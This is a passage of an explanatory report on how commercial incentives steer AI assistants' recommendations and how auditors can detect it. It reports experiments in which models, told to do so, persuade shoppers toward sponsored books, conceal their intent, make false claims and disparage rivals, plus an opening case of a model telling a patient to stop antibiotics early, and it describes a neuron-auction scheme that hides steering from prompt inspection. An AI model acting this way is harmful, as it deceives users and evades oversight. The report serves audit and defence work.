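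Some of the decisions had higher stakes than the price of a fare. When its goal was to get a patient to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite told someone short of money that the remaining pills were "mostly just an expensive precaution". GPT-5.4 mini was told in its prompt to sell seat selection for $120, but it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it.

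## Experiments on people who shop with an assistant

A bad recommendation harms the user only if the user follows it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often shoppers do so by having 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book they expected to receive. When an assistant tried to sell them sponsored books, 61% chose one, compared with 27% when it listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

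### The bookshop experiments

The catalogue held 5,495 real titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Each time the assistant searched it, the software returned the five books that best matched the request and picked one at random as the sponsored book. A shopper who paid no attention to the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning that they filed their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. The first, in January 2026, had three groups:

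- **Search placement.** An ordinary search page showed the sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- **Chat placement.** An assistant showed the sponsored book first in a row of five and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Chat persuasion.** The display was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

In the second experiment, in February, the researchers again told the model to persuade. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted product. For the other group, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

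After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias and decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and let everyone decide again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Kept the book | Change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
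| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate with persuasion was nearly triple the rate for search placement. Chat placement is the better comparison because it differs from persuasion only in lacking the instruction to persuade, which added 34.4 points. Moving from search to chat added 4.4 points, which could be chance. Putting a sponsor's book first influenced few people, which gives some support to companies that sell placement but keep the sales talk out of the answer.

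Each shopper in the chat groups talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The researchers found no significant differences between the models, although models vary widely when a system prompt merely asks them to prioritise sponsors. But with about 80 people per model in each group, the experiment could only have detected differences of roughly 15 points or more. Some newer models may also be less willing to persuade, as GPT-6.1 Sol mostly ignored a similar order in tests by Jiang and colleagues.

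### Who noticed

People who reported bias named the books they thought the assistant favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of those books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who reported no bias. The average score, which they call detection accuracy, was 17.9% for persuasion, 35.1% with the label and warning, and 9.5% when the model concealed its intent.

These scores combine whether people reported bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but on average 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. The group's score is low because most people suspected nothing.

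About 11% of people in the two placement groups reported bias, but most of the books they named were not sponsored, so some of this suspicion was mistaken. Only 14.6% reported bias when the assistant concealed its persuasion, and the difference from either placement group was not statistically significant.

The labelled group's answers are harder to interpret. About 60% of its members reported no bias, although they had read a warning and been shown labels throughout. Some may have missed the labels, while others may have seen them but not counted openly declared promotion as bias. In that case, the question undercounts the people who knew about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the assistant's arguments.

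*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher detection in an earlier experiment. In January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then made a hypothetical choice between them. Despite the paper's title, 61% noticed that the assistant was steering them. They had more help noticing than Salvi's shoppers did. The instructions said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, participants had only two books to watch, and they could earn £2 for a correct answer about the steering.

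People who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose the book the assistant promoted. Across all participants, a book's share of the choices was about 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other book. This figure is not directly comparable to the 34-point effect in the bookshop experiment, because it measures the difference between steering people towards a book and steering them away from it. If neutral advice would have produced a result halfway between the two, steering in each direction changed the choice of only about 18% of people.

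*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, studied 179 people who were not shopping. They used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. For some of them, the chatbot worked products into its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average.

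Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Another asked the chatbot whether someone was paying it to advertise, and it said no.

People rated answers from GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, as more credible and more helpful when the answers contained unlabelled ads. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so a larger study may not find the same difference in ratings. The confusion over links is easier to believe, because links to shops and links to sources look the same in a chat.

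### What a "Sponsored" label changes

In the bookshop experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two groups of about 400. Taken alone, the comparison has a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the label and warning had no effect. Salvi and colleagues compared all ten pairs of groups. Because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, they applied a stricter standard, which raised the p-value to 0.47. The adjusted 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8.

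Labels may still have an effect too small for this experiment to detect reliably. The researchers chose group sizes that could detect an effect of about 10 points. If a label really lowers the rate by 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 37% of the time, even without the stricter standard. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,200 people in each group.

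The result is much better evidence that a label doesn't solve the problem. Even the largest fall in the interval, 15.2 points, would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with 27% when the assistant did not try to persuade them.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a label, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The labelled group also received the warning and the label together, so the effect of each alone is unknown.

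Tang and colleagues found that labels can also fail simply because people don't notice them. They put a blue "Sponsored" link, modelled on search engine labels, at the bottom right of each answer containing an ad. Of the roughly 60 people shown the link, 29 did not notice it and only three or four clicked it (the paper gives both figures for clicks). About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, and many told it to leave them out. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users ask about ads and control them within the conversation.

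A more prominent label would help the people who overlooked that link, but the bookshop experiment suggests it would be less help to those who read the label and still listened to the sales pitch.

The two studies differ on how much a label matters, partly because they measured different things. Tang and colleagues asked people for their opinions, and those who saw the label trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Salvi and colleagues counted people's choices and found no clear change. Both results could be true. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar pattern with assistants that tell users what they want to hear. Explicit warnings lowered people's moral trust in the assistant by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced them.

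Weak labels are an old problem in advertising. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised native ads, which imitate the material around them.

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's own ads, which appear in a separate box. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported on 29 June that OpenAI had changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right of each ad. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to what the labelled group in the bookshop experiment experienced, because users talk to an assistant that openly represents a seller.

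### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues listed eleven techniques. Six promote a book by gushing about it, citing its popularity, linking it to the reader's tastes, praising it in ways that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, making false claims for it, or presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. The other five put readers off a book by adding caveats, describing it flatly, comparing it unfavourably with another book, reporting complaints that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, or making false claims against it.

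The researchers used three language models to check 1,207 conversations for these techniques, and counted a technique only when all three models detected it. The results closely matched two human readers' judgments on a sample. Flat description was among the hardest techniques to identify because it depends on how much effort seems to have gone into a description.

In the persuasion group, gushing language was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of unsponsored books. The gap was 65 points for links to the reader's tastes, 43 for unconfirmed praise and 33 for mentions of popularity. Outright false claims were only 3 points more common, so a deployer that banned them would leave nearly all of the persuasive language in place. The models were also 55 points more likely to add caveats to unsponsored books and 42 points more likely to describe them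 flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Making the unsponsored books look worse was more closely linked to shoppers choosing a sponsored book than praising the sponsored one was. Shoppers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model gave caveats only for the unsponsored books than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points when the model described only the unsponsored books flatly, and 11.8 points when it linked only the sponsored books to the shopper's tastes. Effusive praise showed no clear link, probably because the models used it in almost every conversation, leaving few without it for comparison.

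These figures don't show which techniques caused the shoppers' choices. The models selected techniques as each conversation developed, so a shopper who was already interested in the sponsored book may have received a different pitch from one who was resisting. A proper test would assign the techniques at random.

When the researchers told the models to conceal their intent, the models toned down the pitch. The gap for links to the reader's tastes fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap for flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. The "Sponsored" label had almost no effect on the pitch, except that models sometimes presented a labelled book's sponsorship as a point in its favor.

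### Whether the shoppers lost anything

The choice between the book and $1 was meant to show whether people valued what the assistant had sold them. Across groups, 30.3% to 38.7% of people kept the book, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated "genuine conviction", reasoning that people would have given up a book they did not really want.

That reading is generous, because more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The offer also tests only whether a person values the book at more than a dollar, when the relevant comparison is with the book they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader would have picked a book worth $6 to them, but the assistant talked them into one worth $4. They would turn down the dollar for either book, so the offer would not detect the $2 loss.

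The second decision provides some evidence of regret. In the persuasion group, about 152 people had first kept their book. Once they knew about the sponsorship, 26 of them, or roughly one in six, switched to the cash, while 5 people switched from the cash to the book. The net fall in the number choosing the book was nearly the same in the labelled group, whose members already knew that the assistant was promoting some books. One explanation is that the researchers' description of the experiment as a study of manipulation made a stronger impression than the label had.

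Because of logistical problems, the researchers paid all participants the retail price in cash instead of giving them a book. They learned they would have to do this only after collecting the data, so every participant had chosen believing they would receive a real book.

The experiment measures how often an assistant can redirect a choice, but provides little evidence about whether the buyer is worse off. The software picked the sponsored book at random from five close matches, so sponsored books were on average no more expensive and no worse than the rest. A shopper who switched from one suitable novel to another may have lost nothing. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that the comparison with $1 shows no significant decline under persuasion.

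With real sponsors, the difference could be larger or smaller. An article in ProMarket describes the worrying case where an assistant steers people towards more expensive products that are no better, without their knowledge. But a real advertiser would also target the people most likely to want its products, which could make the persuasion stronger and the purchase more suitable. People choosing a free novel also have less reason to be careful than people spending their own money on a flight or an insurance policy.

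The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, as in the tests of models, so 61.2% shows what a deployer could achieve by telling these models to persuade shoppers, not how much live assistants steer them.

### Where readers prefer an ad to appear

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where a deployer might place ads in an assistant's answers in *LLMAdBench*. For each answer in 258 conversations, they made versions with the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it, each with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People then made 18,576 judgments, comparing the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which read more naturally, which seemed less manipulative and which they preferred overall.

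The researchers converted the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1, so a position that was neither liked nor disliked would score 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Leaving out ties, the share of comparisons that one position would win against another is its score divided by the sum of both scores. For unlabelled ads, the late position would beat the front position about 73% of the time (0.352/(0.352 + 0.132)).

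Readers preferred unlabelled ads woven into the later part of the answer, where they interrupt least, and labelled ads placed after the answer. They also said they would be most likely to click an ad placed after the answer, whether or not it was labelled. If readers act as they say they would, a deployer that labels its ads can use the position readers like best and still get the most clicks. This supports placing ads below the answer, as ChatGPT and Copilot do.

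Ai and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between a labelled ad and an unlabelled one, so their results can't show which one readers prefer. An unlabelled ad late in the answer is also the kind that many of Tang's participants failed to recognise. A high score for that position may mean only that readers found the text smooth, and smooth text makes an ad hard to spot.

Most people dislike the idea of ads in AI answers when they consider it in the abstract. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey of 48 people from April 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads. In that survey, 64.6% thought such ads were unacceptable and 4.2% thought they were acceptable. Many worried about trust and objectivity.

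Ai and colleagues tested eight leading language models as a cheaper replacement for such surveys and found their judgments unreliable. Even the most consistent model gave conflicting verdicts in about a quarter of cases when the order of the two versions was swapped. Most of the models also favoured placing the ad after the answer whether or not it was labelled, so they did not reproduce the effect that labelling had on human readers.

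## Detecting steering in assistants already in use

A shopper can't tell from a single recommendation whether a commission influenced it, and most people in the bookshop experiment suspected nothing. An auditor can learn more by asking for the same recommendation hundreds of times and changing only the sponsor. A deployer can easily run this test on its own assistant, but outsiders rarely can. Their audits of live products have mostly measured how often ads appear, who sees them and whether they are labeled, which doesn't show whether payment changes the advice.

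### The paired test

A paired test keeps the request and the products the same and changes only the sponsorship. Take two flights from Boston to Denver with the same fare, similar times and the same baggage allowance. The auditor then follows these steps:

1. Make airline A the sponsor, ask the assistant to recommend a flight and record its choice.
2. Make airline B the sponsor, change nothing else and ask again.
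3. Repeat with many different requests, shuffling the order of the flights and which airline's name goes with which departure time.
4. Count how often the assistant recommended the sponsor's flight.

Swapping the sponsor lets auditors distinguish steering from an ordinary preference for one airline. Suppose an assistant choosing between airlines A and B recommends A in 80 of 100 trials when A is the sponsor, and in 60 of 100 when B is. It recommends the sponsor's flight in 80 + 40 = 120 of 200 trials, or 60%. An auditor who tested only A's sponsorship would see 80% and attribute the whole 30-point excess over an even split to sponsorship. Most of that excess comes from the assistant's preference for A, which it would probably recommend about 70% of the time with no sponsor.

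Shuffling is necessary because the order of a list also affects how models respond. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that a product's position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in how three models ranked products, while its brand explained 1.2%. If the sponsor's flight always came first, an auditor could easily mistake the effect of its position for loyalty to the sponsor.

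### How many trials a paired test needs

If sponsorship has no effect, the sponsor's flight should win half the time. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called the test's power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of trials they need is then

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

In this formula, p is the true rate at which the sponsor's flight wins, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. If p is 60%, then (0.980 + 0.412) / 0.1 = 13.92, and squaring that gives 194 trials.

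| How often the sponsor's flight really wins | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

In 194 trials, an unbiased assistant would recommend the sponsor's flight about 97 times. The count would usually fall between 84 and 110 by chance, so the auditor would treat 111 or more as evidence of favouritism.

Small biases are hard to detect because halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, but they can still matter to a large deployer. Across a million recommendations, choosing the sponsor 55% of the time would send it 50,000 more customers than an even split would.

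The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Ten answers to one question are not independent if the assistant tends to repeat itself, so an auditor needs many different questions as well as many repeats. An auditor who tests twenty product categories separately should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant is neutral. With thousands of replies to read, an auditor will probably use another model to judge them, which can introduce errors larger than the bias.

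### Why outsiders can rarely run it

Wu and colleagues could choose the sponsor at random because they wrote the system prompt. Someone testing a travel company's live assistant can't do this, because the company decides which airlines pay it. The company usually keeps its contracts confidential, so the tester may not know which flight is sponsored. The tester also can't see the system prompt or the search ranking, and the company can change either during the test. If the assistant recommends the $480 flight 70 times out of 100, the tester can't tell whether that reflects steering without commission data to compare it with.

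This makes promises of neutrality hard to verify. Qiu and Mei's list of official policies includes OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but an outsider can confirm only that OpenAI made the promise. In January 2026, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning cannot tell whether the company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product.

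Comparing accounts can partly get around this problem. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions on the Free plan and the ad-free Plus plan, and check whether the Free plan's answers favor advertisers more. The comparison would be fair only if both accounts used the same model, search tools and settings, which an outsider may not be able to confirm.

Buying ads would give an outsider more control. An auditor working with a small company could use OpenAI's self-serve ad platform to run the company's ads on randomly chosen days, and ask ChatGPT the same questions every day. The auditor would ignore the ad box and count how often the answer itself named the company. If the usual rate was 2%, detecting a rise to 4% would take about 1,140 answers with the ads running and as many without. This would test whether buying an ordinary ad makes ChatGPT more likely to name the company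 in its answers, but it wouldn't detect the effect of a private agreement with a large airline or retailer.

### Who sees ads on ChatGPT

In August 2026, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an early large audit of ChatGPT's ads. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa published *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, which returns to the question of who sees the ads.

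According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 "sock puppets", accounts that imitated people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The researchers used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

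Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds of seeing an ad (the chance of seeing one divided by the chance of not seeing one) were multiplied by 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income. Over a difference of $50,000, the multiplier is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If the poorer account saw ads in 4% of its conversations, the richer one would see them in about 1.5%. Because 0.98 is rounded, the multiplier over $50,000 could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47.

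The result could have arisen without OpenAI or its advertisers deliberately targeting poorer people. Advertisers might have bid more for certain kinds of conversation, or the accounts' conversations might have differed in other ways. The comparison also rests on 91 accounts, which provide far less independent evidence than 127,000 unrelated conversations would. The researchers found no significant effect of race but said their sample was too small to settle the question.

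For steering, the more important finding is that the ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text". This supports OpenAI's claim about where the ads appear, but it doesn't show that advertisers had no influence on the text above the ads, because the researchers couldn't repeat the same queries without the advertisers' payments.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study by the search-marketing company SE Ranking of 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, offers weak evidence on that point. In about 96% of ad placements, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser among the sources for its answer. It would probably cite advertisers more often if buying an ad routinely bought a place in the answer as well. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT would cite the same companies if they did not advertise, and an answer can recommend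 a company without citing its website.

### Ads in the tools that assistants call

An assistant can also pick up ads from the outside tools it uses to search shops or compare services. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call a tool and read the result. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and its operator may have no connection with the deployer. If the server returns a paid listing, the model reads it along with the other results, and the user sees whatever the model includes in its answer.

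In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for such ads in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. They then used inputs written by a language model to call 355,460 tools that appeared only to read information, and got usable results from 214,186. They also examined the code of 122,656 packages that people can install on their own computers. Software flagged possible ads, and language models checked them against a common set of definitions.

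Ads were rare. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of them on 579 servers (0.57% of those that responded) and in 52 packages (0.04%). On 226 of the servers, the ads appeared in the results of the team's own test calls. These percentages don't measure how often the tools are used, and one busy shopping tool with ads could reach more people than thousands of tools that hardly anyone calls. The team treats the count as a lower bound because it excludes 159,724 addresses that required credentials.

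The ads that did appear came with little information. The researchers drew on European Union rules and US Federal Trade Commission guidance to look for five kinds of disclosure in 6,499 ads.

| What came with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| A statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
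| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

Even the 9.3% describes only what the server sent to the model. The researchers did not measure how often a label still appeared in the answer a user would read.

Operators also have a commercial reason to leave ads unlabeled. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents were less likely to choose an item with a "Sponsored" label. This effect was weaker when the system prompt described the agent as working for a booking platform. An operator who labels ads may therefore lose sales to one who doesn't.

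Many of these ads may involve no steering. The researchers counted 2,954 affiliate ads on 97 servers, compared with 197 sponsored ads on nine. An affiliate link pays the operator a commission if someone buys through it, but the operator may have attached it to a result that would have appeared anyway. One site, wem3.ai, wraps affiliate links in redirects on its own address and may earn commissions on ordinary search results this way. Sponsored items are more worrying because the operator adds them to the results, which can change what the model can choose from. The researchers also couldn't confirm that anyone had paid for a given ad.

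They tested whether the ads depended on the user's request. For 171 tools, they repeated questions and then changed either the topic or the intent, for example by turning a bare product name into a request to buy it online. They measured overlap as the number of ads that appeared in both responses divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.94 when the question stayed the same. It fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent changed. Each tool's disclosures stayed the same throughout. Outsiders can run this paired test on the question because they control it, but they can't do the same for the sponsor.

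Inspecting the links helped less than it would on an ordinary website. About 65% hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own address. EasyList, a list that browser ad blockers use to recognise ads, matched only 4.5% of the links. A blocker that relied on link addresses would often also have to block the operator's or the shop's ordinary pages.

### Models that rank their own makers

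A developer may also benefit when its model recommends the developer's other products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) tested this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ranked the companies' AI products for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other uses, and the study compared these rankings with the products' performance on benchmarks. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. The tendency was strongest in OpenAI's models.

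A bias of 0.2 positions is equivalent to moving a product up one place in one of every five rankings. That is small, but it could matter when two products are nearly tied for first place.

Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of how highly a product should rank. A buyer may also care about price or speed, and a model's training data may be older than the benchmark results. A model might have learned more about its own company's products from the company's documentation. Any of these could move a product up the ranking without the company intending it.

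An auditor can't change a product's owner the way a paired test changes the sponsor, but can compare how different companies' models rank the product. If OpenAI's model ranks an OpenAI product second while Google's and Anthropic's models usually rank it third, the difference is harder to explain by the product's quality, since all three are ranking the same product. It could still come from differences in the information available to each model.

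### Favour without any payment

A model can strongly favor a brand that nobody has paid to promote. Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and descriptions. One product in each list had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 10% expected from random choice.

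The preference for the real brand disappeared easily when the invented brand's product was slightly better. When the products were identical, the invented brand won about 4 to 6% of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, it won 64 to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in price, rating, reviews or ingredients. The researchers estimated that a rating 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3% lower, would be enough for it to win half the time. Results varied by model. An invented brand with a slightly better rating beat the real one in 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

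These results complicate the 50% baseline of the paired test. A model with no sponsor may pick a famous brand over an unknown one 95% of the time. Swapping the sponsor still cancels out that preference, but the preference is so strong that sponsorship has little room to show an effect. An auditor would do better to compare two equally famous brands or two invented ones.

Chu and Hou expressed brand preference as a discount, and their method could also measure steering in dollars. An auditor could raise the price of a sponsored product until the assistant recommended it over an unsponsored one only half the time. If the assistant recommended a sponsored $420 flight as often as an unsponsored $390 flight, the sponsorship would be worth $30 to the airline and could cost the customer as much.

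Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a similar preference in search engines that people already use. They put 80 shopping questions from the Italian market, covering sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question with and without a description of the buyer, with web search on and off, and ten times in each condition, for a total of 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google. The most popular fifth of the 1,176 brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand.

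Web search did not remove the preference. One reason may be that what a model learned in training can affect its behavior before any results come back, for instance when it includes a familiar brand's name in its first search query. Gemini also searched the web for only 44% of its answers when search was available.

Popular brands may deserve some of this attention because their products are better or easier to return. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which four models ranked five product pages. The researchers changed the brand name on one page and kept its facts the same. The page ranked lower with an invented name than with its real one. The experiment is close to a paired test, but it varies the brand instead of the sponsor.

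Sellers can also skew recommendations. In Chu and Hou's experiment, adding authoritative claims, including fabricated clinical evidence, to an invented brand's description raised its win rate from about 4% to 73%. Monaco and colleagues found almost no gain from rewriting a page without changing its facts. The two results are compatible if the models respond much more to new claims than to better wording. An outsider could easily mistake the effect of a seller's false claim for that of a payment to the deployer.

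Large brands also tend to buy more advertising. An audit could therefore find that an assistant recommends its advertisers more often than other companies even if advertising payments have no effect on its answers. To show steering, the auditor needs evidence that the preference changes when the payments do.

### Software that looks for ads in the text

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise advertising in an answer. The classifier needs no access to the deployer's systems, so it could run in a user's browser.

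In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on a public collection of 44,727 answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, all of which search the web before answering. The collection's creators had used language models to insert ads into 13,996 of the answers.

An advertiser could change the style of its ads to avoid detection, so the researchers tried this. They classified ads as overt or covert, and as appealing to reason or emotion. An overt ad with a rational appeal might praise a laptop's battery life at length, while a covert one might mention the laptop as one option among several. They then made nine new versions of the test answers by changing the instructions for writing the ads, the model that wrote them, or both.

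The classifiers that located the exact words of an ad remained largely reliable when the style changed. They used entity recognition, a technique usually applied to finding names of people and places in text. Simpler classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, were brittle, which is a practical problem because they are light enough to run on an ordinary phone or laptop, where people would want to block ads.

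Good results on this collection may not carry over to real conversations. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads written by language models, so they had to use artificial ones. Ads appeared in 31% of the collection, which is probably far more than in everyday use. Suppose only 2% of real answers contain a hidden ad, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 19 of the 20 with ads and 49 without, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

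A classifier also detects promotional language, not whether anyone paid for the recommendation. It may flag an assistant that sincerely praises a good product, and it will miss one that plainly names the $480 flight and leaves out the $420 flight.

### Selling influence over a model's neurons

Reading the system prompt would reveal an instruction such as "recommend our partner airline". *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sell recommendations without changing the prompt. Advertisers would buy a change to the model's internal activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it generates an answer.

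The deployer would first find the neurons linked to each brand. For a hotel chain such as Hyatt, the deployer would give the model several fill-in-the-blank sentences whose answer is the brand, and measure how much each neuron raises the probability of the name. It would then subtract the neuron's average effect on the probability of competing brands' names, so that neurons that promote hotels in general score low.

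When a user asks a question, the software would select the k highest-scoring neurons for the sponsor and amplify them:

h̃ᵢ = λhᵢ for the selected neurons, and h̃ᵢ = hᵢ for the rest

Here hᵢ is a neuron's normal activation, h̃ᵢ is the altered one, and λ is a number greater than 1. If λ is 2, a selected neuron's activation rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The software then scales all the activations together back to their original overall size, since large increases can make the text repetitive or incoherent. It repeats this for every token, and the answer favours the sponsor but still reads naturally.

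Advertisers would choose k, the number of neurons to amplify, from a menu whose prices depend on the other advertisers' bids. An advertiser picks the option that maximises v · C(k) − p, where v is what a click is worth to it, C(k) is the probability of a click and p is the price. Suppose a click is worth $2. Amplifying 20 neurons costs 2 cents and gives a 3% chance of a click, for a net value of 6 − 2 = 4 cents. Amplifying 100 costs 5 cents and gives a 4% chance, for a net value of 8 − 5 = 3 cents, so the advertiser chooses 20.

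The design gives users some protection. The deployer sets prices to maximise its revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality, so heavy amplification becomes more expensive or disappears from the menu if it makes answers worse. But the deployer chooses the weight, and a language model produces the score by judging whether the answer is helpful, coherent and responsive. A fluent answer that recommends a suitable hotel could score well even if an equally good hotel nearby costs $60 less.

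Neuron auctions, a research proposal, would steer an assistant toward a sponsor by amplifying certain neurons while the model is running. The evidence would be in the software that runs the model, which must contain the list of neurons and the amount of amplification, and in the records used to bill advertisers. An inspector would find no mention of the sponsor in the system prompt and no change in the model's stored weights. Publishing a system prompt therefore cannot prove that an assistant is neutral.

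### What access to logs and instructions would add

An auditor with the deployer's cooperation, or the legal power to inspect its systems, could run the comparisons that outsiders can't. The records needed depend on which part of the system makes the assistant favour certain products.

| Where favour could enter | What the auditor needs | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact prompt behind each answer | Answers with and without the line about sponsors |
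| Search ranking | Every product found, its position and its commission | The ranking with all commissions set to zero |
| Training | Earlier versions of the model and records of what training rewarded | The versions' answers to the same requests |
| Tools | The results each tool returned | Answers with paid items removed from the results |
| Internal activations | The software that runs the model | Answers with the alterations switched off |

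Contracts matter as much as technical records because they identify the sponsors and show when payments began and ended. If an airline's commission stopped on 1 June, the auditor could compare how often the assistant recommended its flights in May and in June, after allowing for changes in fares and schedules. The logs would show what the assistant recommended to real customers and how much extra those customers paid.

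Steering that comes from training is still difficult to detect. Removing the airline from the system prompt does not remove a preference the model learned from earlier bookings, so a paired test that changes only the prompt could miss it. Comparing versions of the model helps, but a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways. The cleanest test would be to train two copies that differ only in whether bookings earned a reward, but this would be expensive for a large model.

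Logs of real conversations also contain private information, such as someone's debts or medical problems. An auditor can avoid most of this by writing test requests and running them on a copy of the assistant. But the copy must match what customers use, and a deployer could remove the instruction about sponsors before handing it over. To check, the auditor could send the same requests to the public product from ordinary accounts and compare the recommendations.

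## Small industry payments and what physicians prescribe

Outsiders who audit an AI assistant seldom know who has paid its deployer, but drug and device makers' payments to American physicians are public. Since August 2013, these companies have had to report their payments and gifts, including most meals, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Researchers can match these records with the prescriptions that the same physicians write under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The typical payment is a meal worth less than $20, but spending on the promoted drug rises afterwards, by 4% to 8% over a year in two studies that follow individual physicians.

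### One meal and four drugs

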